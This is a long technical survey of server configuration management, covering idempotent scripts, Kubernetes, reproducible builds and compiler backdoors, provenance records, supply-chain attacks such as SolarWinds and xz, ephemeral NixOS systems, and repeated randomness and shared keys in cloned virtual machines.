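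Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016), in *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts*, explain how steps that are each idempotent can form a sequence that is not. They represent a computer's whole state as one number. Step A leaves a negative number alone and turns any other number into 0. Step B removes a minus sign. Repeating either step alone changes nothing further. But if the number starts at −1, running A and then B gives 1, and running both again gives 0.

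They therefore apply a stricter standard. Once a script has succeeded, running it again must not change the server even temporarily. A Chef cookbook that sets a server's time zone fails this standard, because one task writes "UTC" and the next changes it to "Etc/UTC". The file ends up the same after every run, but the two tasks overwrite each other's values.

The researchers also found a way to avoid part of the testing problem that Traugott and Brown had described. They proved that a whole script meets the stricter standard if its steps are idempotent and no step undoes the result of another. Testers can check for such conflicts by testing the steps in pairs. Ten steps can run in millions of orders but form only 45 pairs. These tests can still miss a conflict, since two steps may work together in one situation and conflict in another. The proof also does not cover files outside the script.

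Hanappi and colleagues found five unreported faults in 101 Puppet modules, which they selected partly for their custom commands. Their tool also caught every fault in 11 further scripts with known problems. One of the new faults was in the most popular module for installing the GlassFish application server, a module with over 12,000 downloads. The module downloads an archive, unpacks it and installs the program. If the run stops after unpacking, the next run tries to unpack the archive again, and the unpacking program prompts for confirmation before replacing the existing files. With nobody there to respond, it reports an error, and Puppet skips every step that depends on the unpacking. The server can stay stuck however many times Puppet runs.

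The Tomcat and GlassFish scripts are a problem for Burgess's claim that the starting condition becomes unimportant when a tool can repair a system. They fail only from certain half-finished states, which are the kind of accident that repeated correction should fix. In Burgess's defence, he wanted tools to make small, independent corrections, and many of the faults came from custom commands that do not follow that rule. But Hummer and colleagues conclude that well-designed building blocks are not enough, because developers combine them in ways that create hidden dependencies.

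Research on such faults was slow to develop. In *Where Are The Gaps?*, Rahman, Mahdavi-Hezaveh and Williams (2018) surveyed 31 papers on configuration scripts and related tools. They found that 52% proposed or extended a tool or framework, and they called for more study of defects. In *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) have since examined 447 open-source repositories and 94 private projects from the retail software firm VTEX and the bank Nubank. They found that idempotence defects were infrequent but persistent in both groups. This low frequency is compatible with the earlier tests, because defect records may miss faults that appear only after an interrupted run.

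Wrong configuration data was a much more frequent defect in the 2025 study. Neither method protects against it, because a correcting tool will keep restoring the wrong value and a golden image will copy it to every new server.

Many operators have settled on a mixture of Burgess's approach and Traugott's. *GLITCH* (2022) cites a survey of industry experts in which 52.2% used Ansible, 36.3% Chef and 29.5% Puppet, with some using more than one. Puppet works out how to reach the desired state. Ansible and Chef encourage operators to write steps that run in a fixed order, as Traugott recommended, although many of those steps check the server first and change it only if necessary.

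### A correcting loop for replaceable instances

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, combines correction and replacement more fully. An operator writes a file called a manifest, which might specify forty instances of a particular image. Kubernetes repeatedly compares the manifest with what is running. If three instances have crashed, it starts three new ones from the image, and if two extra instances are running, it shuts two down. When the operator names a new image in the manifest, Kubernetes gradually replaces the old instances with new ones.

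This applies Burgess's loop to the whole fleet. The instruction "keep forty instances running" is idempotent, whereas "start forty instances" would add another forty each time the loop ran. Inside each instance, the operator does the opposite, changing the software only by replacing the image. Hirschfeld (2018) told a conference of reliability engineers that replacing images makes it possible to manage the fleet this way, because operators who have made their software packages immutable can let a platform like Kubernetes run them. The platform only has to start another instance instead of repairing one.

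The combination avoids much of the trouble with half-finished corrections, because a new instance starts from a complete image whatever happened to the old one. It still has a gap that Traugott would recognize, because Kubernetes counts instances and can check whether they respond properly, but does not normally compare their files with the image. An instance that someone has edited by hand stays in the fleet as long as it passes its health checks, until a crash or a new release removes it, unless the operator has a separate tool for detecting drift.

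## How a master image is checked: rebuilding it or trusting a signed record

Even if every server matches its golden image, an attacker may have hidden a back door in the image itself. The image's hash doesn't show what went into it.

People write and review source code, but servers run binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Binaries are much harder to read. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) point out in *Reproducible Builds* that almost everyone now downloads binaries that somebody else compiled. Even a user who has studied the source can't tell whether the binary came from it. A golden image consists largely of such binaries.

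To check the connection, operators can have several parties repeat the build and compare results, or they can trust one well-protected builder and the signed statement it issues.

### Rebuilding and comparing hashes

A build is reproducible if everyone who starts from the same source code, tools and supporting software gets a bit-for-bit identical result, regardless of the date, the machine's name or other details of the build environment.

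Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, lets others check its packages by rebuilding them. When Debian builds a package, it also writes a file that lists the exact source version, the versions of all software used in the build, and the hash of the result. A rebuilder installs the same versions, builds the package again and compares hashes. The rebuilder can then publish a signed statement that this source and environment produced a package with this hash. Before installing a downloaded package, a user compares its hash with those the rebuilders have published, and stops if they differ.

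The standard is strict because a tiny difference can matter. Vagrant Cascadian of the Reproducible Builds project gave an example in a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site. OpenSSH, a remote-login program, once had an off-by-one counting error that let users gain privileges they shouldn't have. Someone could fix that error, or reintroduce it, by editing the binary directly.

### Why honest builds differ

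Most mismatches between a rebuild and the original have innocent causes. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) breaks down 422 problems documented as of November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30%, randomness for 17% and file paths for 16%.

C has a built-in macro that the compiler replaces with the current date, so source code that uses it produces a different binary each day. The Reproducible Builds project addresses this with SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that gives build tools a fixed date to use instead, usually the date of the last change to the source. The major compilers GCC and Clang both support it, according to *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026).

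File order causes trouble because an operating system may list the files in a folder in any order. The build system for PikePDF, a library for handling PDF files, combined its source files in whatever order it received them. Sorting the list first solves the problem.

Other differences come from the machine. A binary may contain the name of the folder it was built in, or an identifier for that build. An archive may record which user created it, so Lamb's copy would differ from Zacchiroli's. Developers can set the tools to leave out such details or use fixed values. Randomness is harder to remove, because some programs go through a table in an unpredictable order, or run several tasks at once and record them in the order they finish.

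The makers of Bitcoin's main program and of the Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities, avoided many of these problems by building in a sandbox, a sealed environment that looks the same on every machine. Bitcoin's developers did this to make sure nobody had altered the program to steal users' money. But Lamb and Zacchiroli note that sandboxes slow builds down, restrict developers' choice of tools and usually don't remove randomness inside the build. They prefer to fix the programs and tools so that only legitimate inputs can affect the result.

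Debian's test system finds what needs correcting by building each package twice, in environments that differ in more than 30 ways. For example, it sets the second machine's clock 18 months ahead and reverses the order in which that machine lists files. If the results differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both, including any nested archives, and converts their contents into readable text. In the documentation package *dolfinx-doc*, it found a generated file with the same entries in a different order. An engineer still had to decide whether to correct the package or the file-generating tool, which many other packages also used.

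This work has uncovered ordinary faults too. Diffoscope revealed that documentation generated with Doxygen contained links to a temporary folder on the build machine, which were broken for everyone else. Drexel and colleagues found a security-relevant packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, which websites use to obtain the certificates that secure their connections.

### Naming a package by its inputs

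Two rebuilders can compare results only if they started from the same inputs. Dolstra, Löh and Pierron (2010), in *NixOS*, criticize conventional packages for not recording exactly which inputs were used. A package may require "Python 2.4 or later", but the finished binary has no record of which Python the builder used.

Their package manager, Nix, treats a build as a mathematical function. The inputs are a build script, its settings and every piece of software it depends on, and the output is a package that never changes afterward. Nix computes a hash of all the inputs and puts it in the name of the package's folder, such as *c6gddm8rkc05w6pmijrwp6zb76ph3prs-firefox-3.5.7*. If someone changes the compiler or a library, the hash changes, and the new package goes into a new folder. The old one stays in place, so an administrator can roll back to it. Separate folders also prevent the problem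 with the five Apache packages, where the last one installed overwrote a file from the others.

However, Nix computes the hash in the name from the build's inputs. If the build script copies the current time into the program, two machines can produce different files under the same name. Rebuilders who use Nix therefore still have to compare their outputs.

### How much protection three rebuilders give

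Suppose a user consults three rebuilders, and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each one, independently of the others. If the user installs a package only when all three report the same hash as the download, the attacker has to control all three. The probability is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

Lamb and Zacchiroli also consider a looser rule, in which the user trusts whichever hash more than half the rebuilders report. The attacker then needs only two of the three, and the probability of a successful attack rises to 0.725%, about 1 in 138. Under the stricter rule, however, an attacker who controls just one rebuilder can block a genuine security update by reporting a false hash, and the chance of controlling at least one is 14.3%.

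These figures depend on the rebuilders being independent of one another, which is hard to achieve. Drexel and colleagues found only a few platforms that test packages in this way, and the Reproducible Builds project maintained most of them. Platforms with the same administrators can fail together. The researchers set up their own verifier for Arch Linux, another version of Linux, on a refurbished PC, although building every official package required a machine with at least 32 GB of memory. Adding a rebuilder can therefore be inexpensive, but someone outside the project has to be willing to run it.

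### When every rebuilder uses the same compiler

Separate administrators don't help if all the rebuilders use the same compiler and an attacker has altered it. All three rebuilders would produce the same malicious binary, and their hashes would match. If there is a 1% chance of this, the chance of a false approval rises from 0.0125% to about 1.01%. Adding a hundred more rebuilders with the same compiler could not bring it below 1%.

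In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how such a compiler could escape notice. The attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler does two extra things. When it compiles a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords, it adds a back door. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both tricks to that version. The attacker compiles this source once, then removes the changes from it. From then on, each compiler binary passes the tricks to the next, and reviewing the source will never reveal them because the source of both programs is clean.

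Attacks through compilers have happened in practice. According to LWN's report, XcodeGhost used a compiler back door in 2015 to add malicious code to some 4,000 apps in Apple's App Store.

David A. Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling as a test for Thompson's attack. It requires the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from elsewhere. The tester compiles that source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again.

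The first result will not match the suspect bit for bit, because the two compilers translate code differently. But if the second compiler is clean, the first result should behave as the source specifies. When that result compiles the source again, it should produce the same binary as a clean version of the suspect would. If the suspect contains Thompson's tricks, the final binary will lack them and the two files will differ. The comparison works only if the compiler's own build is reproducible, since otherwise clean files would differ too. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to review the source.

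Bootstrappable builds reduce how much binary code anyone has to trust at the start. Many compilers are written in the language they compile. For example, building Java's development kit requires an existing copy of the kit. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to avoid such loops by starting from a very small binary, or ideally from code that people can read, and using it to build a simple compiler. That compiler builds a better one, and so on until the chain reaches a modern compiler. Drexel and colleagues think that both kinds of build, combined with regular independent reviews of the source, can effectively eliminate compromises in the build process.

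### Trusting a protected builder

Instead of repeating a build, an operator can protect the machine that does it and keep a signed record of what it did. This provenance record identifies the finished file by its hash and lists the source, the builder and the build process. Before starting servers from an image, the operator's software checks the signature, the hash, and whether the source and builder are the expected ones. The hash check detects an image substituted after the build, and the source check detects one built from an unapproved copy of the source.

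The best case for this approach comes from practitioners at a series of summits organized by researchers at the Secure Software Supply Chain Center in the United States. Each summit had fewer than 20 practitioners, and the rules forbade identifying speakers, so the reports record what some experienced people think but not how common each view is.

*S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (Zahan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners at the summit were skeptical about relying on many rebuilders and asked how many would have to agree before anyone could trust the result. They preferred the idea of a trusted builder. Some already required signed records for every release, using a system called in-toto, to prove that the source the builder fetched matched what the company released. One company had nevertheless rebuilt 40% of 10,000 packages.

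*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at the September 2024 summit called reproducible builds an important goal that remained difficult to achieve. This difficulty had already led SLSA, a set of graded security requirements for building software, to drop reproducible builds in version 1.0. As an alternative, the report mentions checking that a binary corresponds to its source without requiring identical bits, and claims that this gives the same guarantee. That claim seems too strong, because someone then has to decide which differences are harmless.

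Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues (2025), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, report a more basic objection from some participants, who found it interesting that two builds could give identical output but saw no value in it. They did value verifiable data about how a build was done. One participant suggested that companies should at least aim to be able to rebuild their software, even if the result was not identical.

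With signed records, the builder has to do the work only once. A record can also cover software whose source is secret, or an artifact that nobody else can rebuild, which may include an AI model's weights. In its 2025 *Collaborative Working Sessions*, the Reproducible Builds project noted that people in industry often preferred signed records, partly because they help investigators work out what happened after an attack.

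The weakness of a signed record is that the operator has to trust the builder. The 2024 summit's participants warned that a producer's statements about its own security can be misleading or fabricated. An attacker who controls the builder may be able to get a valid signature for a false record. A contributor to the Reproducible Builds mailing list wrote in *Call for real-world scenarios prevented by RB practices* that protecting the build environment is worthwhile but weak on its own, because an attacker has to succeed only once.

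A rebuild can test whether a signed record is accurate, and the record makes the rebuild easier by giving the exact source and tools to use. Debian's build files, when their makers sign them, already serve as both a signed record and a guide to rebuilding. An operator could use signed records for every image and have an outside party rebuild the most important ones.

### The case against rebuilding

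Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, argued in a 2020 essay that users don't need reproducible builds. To check that a vendor's binary matches the source, someone has to compile the source. That person then has a trusted binary and can use it whether or not it matches the vendor's. A user who leaves the check to somebody else could download the software from that person instead.

This is a good argument about one cautious user, but many people can benefit from a single check. If one rebuilder finds a mismatch and publishes it, everyone who downloaded the package has a warning. According to extracts in *Finding Backdoors in Freedom Software vs Non-Freedom Software*, a discussion on the forum of the privacy-focused operating system Whonix, Ormandy conceded that experts could use reproducible builds to watch for compromised build servers, but added that attackers more often steal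 the keys used to sign software or tamper with its source.

Ormandy also argued that a malicious vendor can put a deliberate security flaw in the source and let everyone reproduce it faithfully. Whonix replied that reproducible builds are meant to force attackers into the source, because people can review source more easily than binaries. Ormandy doubted this, since a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

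Morten Linderud, an Arch Linux developer, replied to Ormandy's essay in a message with the same title, *You don't need reproducible builds* (Linderud, 2020). Linderud objected that Ormandy assumed one company supplies both source and binary. Arch and Debian mostly package other people's programs, and a rebuilder can get the source directly from the people who wrote them. A compromised distributor therefore cannot give the rebuilder altered source to match its altered binary. Linderud accepted that reproducible builds do not protect against deliberate flaws in the original source.

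In *Reproducible Builds* (2024), a later critic who maintains the Rust programming language in openSUSE, another version of Linux, tried to measure the benefit of rebuilding by going through a list of 78 attacks on software supply chains. Rebuilding might have detected only three of them, and the critic thought each had an easier defence, such as keeping signing keys in secure hardware. About 30 of the attacks involved malicious code in the source. The critic also objected to the labour of keeping builds identical and the electricity needed to compile everything two or three times.

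The maintainer described these thoughts as "very not scientific", and the list was probably incomplete. It also contains only attacks that somebody discovered. Tampering inside a build is hard to notice if nobody repeats the build, so the list may be missing attacks that rebuilding might catch. Even so, the count suggests that attackers often get into the source. An operator who spends a limited budget entirely on rebuilding will reproduce any malicious code they put there.

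### SolarWinds and xz

Two well-known attacks show where each method fails. In the first, discovered in December 2020, attackers added malicious code to SolarWinds' Orion product while the company was building it. This led to a severe data breach across several branches of the US government.

The openSUSE maintainer argued that reproducible builds would not have caught the SolarWinds attack, because the compromised machines would have produced the same malicious binary each time. That is true only if every rebuild runs on machines the attackers control. A rebuild from clean source on a separate machine would have given a different hash. But Orion's source was not public, so SolarWinds would have had to do the rebuild itself or give the source to someone it trusted.

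A provenance record would probably have looked normal, because the compromised build system could have validly signed the file and attributed it to the right source. Stronger protection around the builder might have kept the attackers out, and monitoring the build for unexpected activity might have exposed them, but the signature alone would have given customers false reassurance.

The second attack, discovered in March 2024, began much earlier in the process. It targeted xz, a compression library that some versions of Linux loaded indirectly into the program that handles remote logins. Over a long period, the attacker gained the trust of the project's main maintainer and became a maintainer too. The attacker then hid a back door in the build scripts and test files. It would have given access to machines that ran the affected versions. Another developer found the back door by accident before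 it spread widely, although some affected files remained in old container images.

Neither method would have stopped it. The project's official release archive was malicious, so anyone who rebuilt from it would have got the same malicious binary. A provenance record would have accurately shown that a trusted builder had used the official archive. Open Source Security's *trusting trusting trust* (2016) warned eight years earlier that a supplier could add a back door during development or release and still provide reproducible builds.

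At its 2025 sessions, the Reproducible Builds project discussed extending its checks back to the step where developers turn their source into a release archive. This would catch changes that appear only in the archive, but not malicious files that a trusted maintainer has added openly to the project's source. It is difficult partly because projects disagree on whether the archive or the version history is the official source. Participants in the March 2025 summit discussed requiring several people to check each change, and one called build scripts the place "where everyone has blind spots".

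An operator of golden images therefore needs someone to examine the recipe as well as the build. If only one person understands the recipe, that person can put something in the master that will pass both checks.

### Who uses these methods

Williams and Migues (2025) found in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* that few companies had adopted either method. They used interviews from 2022 and 2023 with 61 practitioners at nine companies to score each company on 73 security tasks, from 0 (not started) to 1 (finished) in steps of 0.25.

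Reproducible builds averaged 0.03, which tied for the lowest score. Companies were scored in steps of 0.25, so an average of 0.03 across nine companies implies that one had reached the first step, typically a single team trying the method, and the other eight had not begun. The companies saw some value in reproducible builds but were put off by the time and resources needed to build everything more than once.

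Supplying provenance records to customers scored little higher, with an average of 0.08. That score does not measure how many companies kept such records for their own use. All nine companies had mature security groups and were working on this kind of risk, so less committed companies had probably done less.

Debian has gone much further. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the share of its packages that were reproducible rose from 24% to 96% through a decade of small corrections across the whole collection. In May, Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now keeps new packages out of "testing", the collection that will become the next stable release, if they fail the check. It also blocks updates that would make a reproducible package in testing no longer reproducible.

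Debian's announced rule still allows packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible, although press reports called reproducible builds mandatory. Machine Herald's *Debian Starts Blocking Non-Reproducible Packages From Testing* (2026) put the pass rate at 98.29% for packages that are the same on every type of processor. That site's articles are written by AI, and the figure leaves out packages compiled for particular processors. A high overall rate can also hide failures in important packages. The project's 2025 notes listed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the GCC compiler among the packages that were not reliably reproducible.

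In a comparison by Drexel and colleagues, 75.8% of Arch Linux's packages were reproducible in November 2023, compared with 95.2% for a Debian release. However, Arch had developed rebuilderd, a tool that lets outsiders run their own checks on both Arch and Debian packages.

These percentages refer to individual packages. A golden image assembled from reproducible packages can still be impossible to reproduce, because the assembly adds its own dates, file order and machine details. Tails, a privacy-focused version of Linux that starts from a USB stick, has made its installation images fully reproducible.

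## Persistent state: what outlives a replaced server

An operator can verify every file in a golden image, but a server started from it soon holds files that weren't in the image. Some of those files have to survive when the operator replaces the server, so replacement may only move configuration drift into whatever the operator keeps, rather than end it.

*Why bother with immutable infrastructure?* argues that replacing servers ends configuration drift, because no server can then miss an update. Much of the work at the review site Yelp for the engineer who wrote it was making sure that old and new servers ran the same configuration, and that no old server kept "zombie" settings. *Encypted Btrfs Root with Opt-in State on NixOS* (2020) claims that erasing a machine's disk at every startup "enforces elimination" of drift.

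The opposing argument is that a new server can still read old files. If someone edited a settings file two years ago and the operator kept that file on separate storage, every replacement server follows the edit. *Three Years of Ephemeral NixOS* (2025) warns that leftover files can be "load-bearing", meaning a system depends on them although its owner doesn't control them. Traugott and Brown left user data out of their definition of congruence, so a fleet could meet their standard and still differ in the files it retains.

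### Four kinds of persistent state

What an operator keeps falls into four kinds:

- User data is what the server exists to store, such as orders, documents and messages. No image can recreate it.
- Identity is whatever other machines use to recognize this one, including private keys, certificates and machine identifiers. It often has to survive on one server, and usually no other server should have it.
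- Local settings are choices that somebody made on the machine itself, such as a Wi-Fi password or an edited file in */etc*, the directory where Linux programs look for their settings.
- Logs record what happened on the server, and caches hold data that a program could fetch or compute again. An operator can usually delete a cache, but needs the logs after a fault or a break-in, which is often when the server most needs replacing.

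Configuration drift builds up mainly in local settings, so discarding those and keeping the other three kinds of state would remove most of it. In practice, the kinds are hard to separate. An application may store its settings in the same database as its customers' records, and an AI agent's saved memories are user data that also change how it behaves. On Linux, the directory */var/lib* can hold all of these except most logs.

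### A disk that starts blank at every boot

Graham Christensen (2020) tried to make the separation explicit in *Erase your darlings*. He works on NixOS, a version of Linux built on the Nix package manager. His method is for long-running servers that operators can't simply delete and replace. He thought these servers needed good tools the most.

NixOS can start with only two directories: */boot*, which holds the files needed to start the computer, and */nix*, which holds the programs and read-only system configurations. At startup, the boot loader passes the name of one configuration to the startup code, which creates any missing directories and links that configuration's settings files into */etc*. Anything else on the main disk is left over from use.

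Christensen's disk uses ZFS, a file system that can save a snapshot of a storage area and return to it later. When he installs a machine, he creates the main storage area and takes a snapshot while it is still empty. Early in every startup, a command returns the area to that snapshot. He puts */nix*, users' home directories and a directory called */persist* in separate areas, which the command does not affect.

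He then had to choose what to save in */persist*. He gives five examples:

| Kept item | Kind | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private key for WireGuard, a private network program | Identity | Other machines on the network no longer recognize this one |
| SSH host keys, for remote logins | Identity | People logging in get a warning that the server may be an impostor |
| Web certificates | Identity | The server has to request new ones at every boot, and issuers limit how many they grant |
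| Network connections | Local settings | The machine forgets its Wi-Fi passwords |
| Bluetooth devices | Local settings | The owner has to pair each device again |

Three of the five concern identity, and the owner has good reason to keep them. But Christensen also keeps every home directory in full, so anything that users install or edit there survives, and drift can continue. Even */persist* can collect leftovers. His instructions create a folder for the SSH keys at */persist/etc/ssh* but then tell the SSH server to keep them in */persist/ssh*, so the first folder stays empty and remains after every reboot.

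Christensen found the method a bit scary for the first few weeks because he didn't know whether he was losing something important. ZFS can list every file that has changed since the blank snapshot, which shows an owner what the next restart will delete. He later used the method on database servers, build servers, laptops and the small computer that opens his garage door. He gives no figures for faults before and after the change.

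### Three years of erasing

*Three Years of Ephemeral NixOS*, which OSNews credits to the website Tuxes.uk, reports on a desktop, a laptop, a home storage server, a router and a rented virtual server. OSNews called the idea "absolutely insane" but said it seemed to work surprisingly well.

The combined list of kept items has about twenty entries, and an owner could easily overlook some of them. The router keeps a record of the network addresses it has lent to other devices so that it doesn't give two devices the same address. Machines save when each scheduled job last ran. Machines without a battery-powered clock also need a recent time to start from.

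The writer says the state of a machine shrank to about 1 MB, compared with 20 to 30 GB for a usual main disk. This comparison makes the reduction look larger than it is, because the usual disk includes the installed programs, which NixOS keeps in */nix*, and the 1 MB can hardly include the personal files, downloads and media on the same list. Size is also a poor measure of drift, since one wrong line in a settings file can stop a server from working.

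*Three Years of Ephemeral NixOS* also describes erasing the record of which number belongs to each user account. Linux stores a file's owner as a number, so if a later startup assigned the numbers differently, a kept file could belong to the wrong account. The writer had had no problems from erasing only part of an application's data, but expected something to break eventually.

The method was supposed to reduce upkeep, but the writer probably spent more time on it than users of ordinary systems spend on theirs. The writer planned to fix this by keeping more data, starting with the browser's stored data. *Ephemeral root partition on NixOS using ZFS* (2025) describes a setup that keeps much more, including all of */var/lib* and the logs. Its owner doesn't have to check each program's files, but any unrecorded change a program makes in */var/lib* also survives.

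The erasing command also needs maintenance. Christensen's version doesn't work with a newer way of starting NixOS. *NixOS as a server, part 1* replaced a similar command in 2023 after a warning that it could cause data loss, then changed the replacement in 2024 because a reader reported that it didn't work. If the command fails without an error message, the machine keeps accumulating files while its owner believes it starts clean.

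These reports come mostly from enthusiasts describing their own computers, so they are weak evidence about large fleets. They do show that a short list of state to preserve takes continuing work to maintain, and that people reduce this work by adding to the list.

### Keeping everything outside the operating system

Lennart Poettering's *Fitting Everything Together* (2022) proposes a design that requires no such list. Poettering is a developer of systemd, the software that starts and supervises programs on most Linux systems. He would put the whole operating system in one directory, */usr*, and seal it. The computer checks each piece of */usr* against a signed hash when reading it, so it can detect changes made while the machine was off. Settings, application data and home directories stay in separate places that programs can write to.

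The disk has room for two versions of */usr*. An update writes the new version into the unused space, adds a matching kernel, and changes nothing else. Each machine creates its own keys when it first starts, so the image never contains them.

Christensen's machine deletes whatever its owner has not chosen to keep, whereas Poettering's keeps everything outside */usr* until the owner asks for a factory reset. A hand edit in */etc* on Poettering's machine therefore survives every update. He accepts this and notes that configuration tools can still work on those files, so Burgess's method could apply to the part the image doesn't cover. In 2022, nobody had built a system that combined all the pieces in this way.

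Some image-based versions of Linux, such as Fedora Silverblue, merge local settings into each new image. The system compares the machine's current settings with the old image's defaults, keeps any file that someone has edited, and replaces the rest with the new image's defaults. An edited file can therefore miss a later security improvement to the default, but administrators can list the files that differ.

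Such a system can also let an owner change part of the operating system. In *Poettering* (2022), a discussion of the proposal on LWN, one critic complained that fixing a single library in a sealed image means rebuilding the image and restarting the computer, which loses whatever its programs had in memory. A developer of rpm-ostree, the tool behind Silverblue, replied that replacing one component on one machine was a "first class operation" in rpm-ostree. That solves the critic's problem, but two machines that started from the same image can then run different software.

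### Why rollback is only partial

In Poettering's design, a computer that repeatedly fails to start on a new version automatically returns to the previous one. This reverts only the kernel and */usr*, not the data the newer software wrote.

Suppose the shop with forty web servers stores each delivery address as one line of text. Version 2 of its software stores the street, town and postcode in separate fields and leaves the old field empty. The operator releases version 2 at noon, and customers place 600 orders before someone finds a serious fault at five o'clock. The operator then starts forty servers from the version 1 image, and all of them start correctly. But version 1 reads addresses from the old field, which is empty for those 600 orders. Restoring the database from a noon backup would delete the orders altogether.

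Engineers avoid this by spreading the change over several releases, a method known as "expand and contract". They first add the new fields to the database, which version 1 ignores. They then release the software in this order:

| Release | Writes addresses to | Reads addresses from | Can return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old field | Old field | |
| 1.1 | Both | Old field | 1 |
| 1.2 | Both | New fields | 1.1 or 1 |
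| 2 | New fields | New fields | 1.2 |

Once every server runs version 1.1, a separate program fills in the new fields for earlier orders. If it ran sooner, servers still on version 1 could add more orders without the new fields. The engineers delete the old field last, when they are sure they won't need version 1.2 again.

Returning from version 2 directly to 1.1 would bring back the original problem, because 1.1 reads a field that version 2 no longer fills. Returning to version 1 from either of the middle releases is safe for customers, but the new fields go out of date, and the engineers have to refill them before the next attempt. An operator therefore has to know which formats each image can read, as well as whether it passed its tests.

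### Random numbers that repeat

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and copy state that should differ between servers. An example is the secret data that a random number generator keeps in memory and uses to compute each new number. A full snapshot of a running virtual machine includes its memory, unlike a disk image, so two machines started from the same snapshot may produce the same "random" numbers.

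Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that attackers could exploit the randomness a virtual machine reuses when it is restored from a snapshot. They restored a machine twice from the same snapshot and visited a different secure website each time. In all three trials, Firefox sent both sites the same secret value if the user had not moved the mouse enough to supply fresh randomness. The browser and website derive their encryption keys from this value, so the owner of one site could decrypt intercepted traffic to the other.

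For web servers, the damage could be permanent. The researchers tested a server that signed messages with DSA, a digital signature method. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, the server picks a random number *k*, computes a number *r* from it, and then calculates

*s* = (*h* + *x* · *r*) / *k* (mod *q*),

where *x* is the server's private key and *q* is a public number. "Mod *q*" means that the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *q*. Anyone can see *r* and *s*. If the server signs two different messages with the same *k*, then *r* is also the same, and an attacker can calculate

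*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) (mod *q*)

*x* = (*s*₁ · *k* − *h*₁) / *r* (mod *q*).

The attacker now has the private key and can impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek restored a server five times in each of six setups and compared the results in pairs, ten per setup. With the virtual machine software VirtualBox, every pair repeated the randomness used for signing. With VMware, zero to six of the ten pairs in each setup did, depending largely on timing.

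They did not expect these particular faults to affect disk-only snapshots, which include most golden images, because a machine that boots from disk starts its programs afresh. But *Random numbers are hard* points out that a machine started repeatedly from one disk image can also repeat its output until it has gathered enough new randomness.

In *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues (2014) tested the random numbers that Linux produces after an ordinary boot and after a restored snapshot. After an ordinary boot, they found weaknesses only in the first numbers. After a restored snapshot, Linux could repeat its output for much longer, so a program could not make itself safe simply by asking the operating system for fresh numbers. When the researchers turned off a standard security feature that shuffles the layout of memory and restored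 each snapshot twice, 23 of 30 snapshots produced identical RSA private keys. With the feature on, 1 of 27 repeated one of the two prime numbers that make up a key, which is enough to break it.

Full snapshots have since become more attractive to cloud companies. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, report that Amazon could restore a small virtual machine in as little as 4 milliseconds, while preparing one from scratch could take up to a minute. They warn that clones of the same snapshot may give different database records the same supposedly unique identifier. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) adds that clones may share a memory layout, which makes them easier to attack, and suggests making a new snapshot periodically.

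One remedy is a number that the host changes whenever it clones or restores a virtual machine. Programs that check this number can discard their old random-number data. Windows' own cryptography software does this, but other programs need changes to benefit. Brooker and colleagues also wrote a Linux feature that wipes selected memory before the snapshot, which keeps random-number data and other secrets out of it.

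### Keys that turn up on many machines

If the person who builds a disk image leaves a private key inside, the image can spread that key even when the random number generator works correctly. *Pouring Cloud Virtualization Security Inside Out* (2014) describes an earlier study by Bugiel and colleagues that found old SSH host keys in some public images on Amazon's cloud. Anyone who downloads such an image can impersonate the servers that use its key.

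In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) searched 337,171 container images and found private keys or other secrets in 8.5% of them. They then scanned the internet and found 740 of the leaked keys in use on 275,269 machines. They chose the images through search terms, so the 8.5% may not hold for container images in general.

Machines can share keys for other reasons. A company may deliberately install one key on a group of servers that run its website. Machines may also create their keys separately but with poor randomness. Heninger (2017) described in a talk how she, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman collected keys from across the internet in 2012 to see what cryptography looked like in practice, and accidentally found faults in random number generation. A faulty random number generator in Debian's version of a cryptography library also made many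 machines choose from a small set of keys. In 2013, 31,111 SSH servers still had such keys, or 0.34% of those using RSA.

Comparing RSA keys can show whether a fault came from copying a finished key or from repeating the randomness used to generate it. Each public key contains the product of two secret primes, which is normally too large for anyone to factor. But if two machines choose one prime in common, an attacker can find it by computing the largest number that divides both products. For example, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, so they are 7 × 11 and 7 × 13. Copying a finished key would have copied both primes, so a single shared prime points to repeated randomness, either from a poor generator or from a cloned snapshot. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025) found keys that attackers could still factor and that their owners had not revoked. These keys belonged to people logging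 in to servers, so they provide little evidence about server images.

A scan alone cannot show why two machines have the same key. An investigator who has the image can check it for the key before starting it. If the key is already there, the machines got it from the image. If two new instances generate the same key after they start, the cause is poor randomness in key generation.

The usual precaution is to remove all keys from the master and let each server create its own at first boot, as in Poettering's design. But a replacement server then has a new identity, and other machines have to be set up to trust it. The alternative is to store the old server's key elsewhere and pass it to the replacement, so the key also outlives the server.

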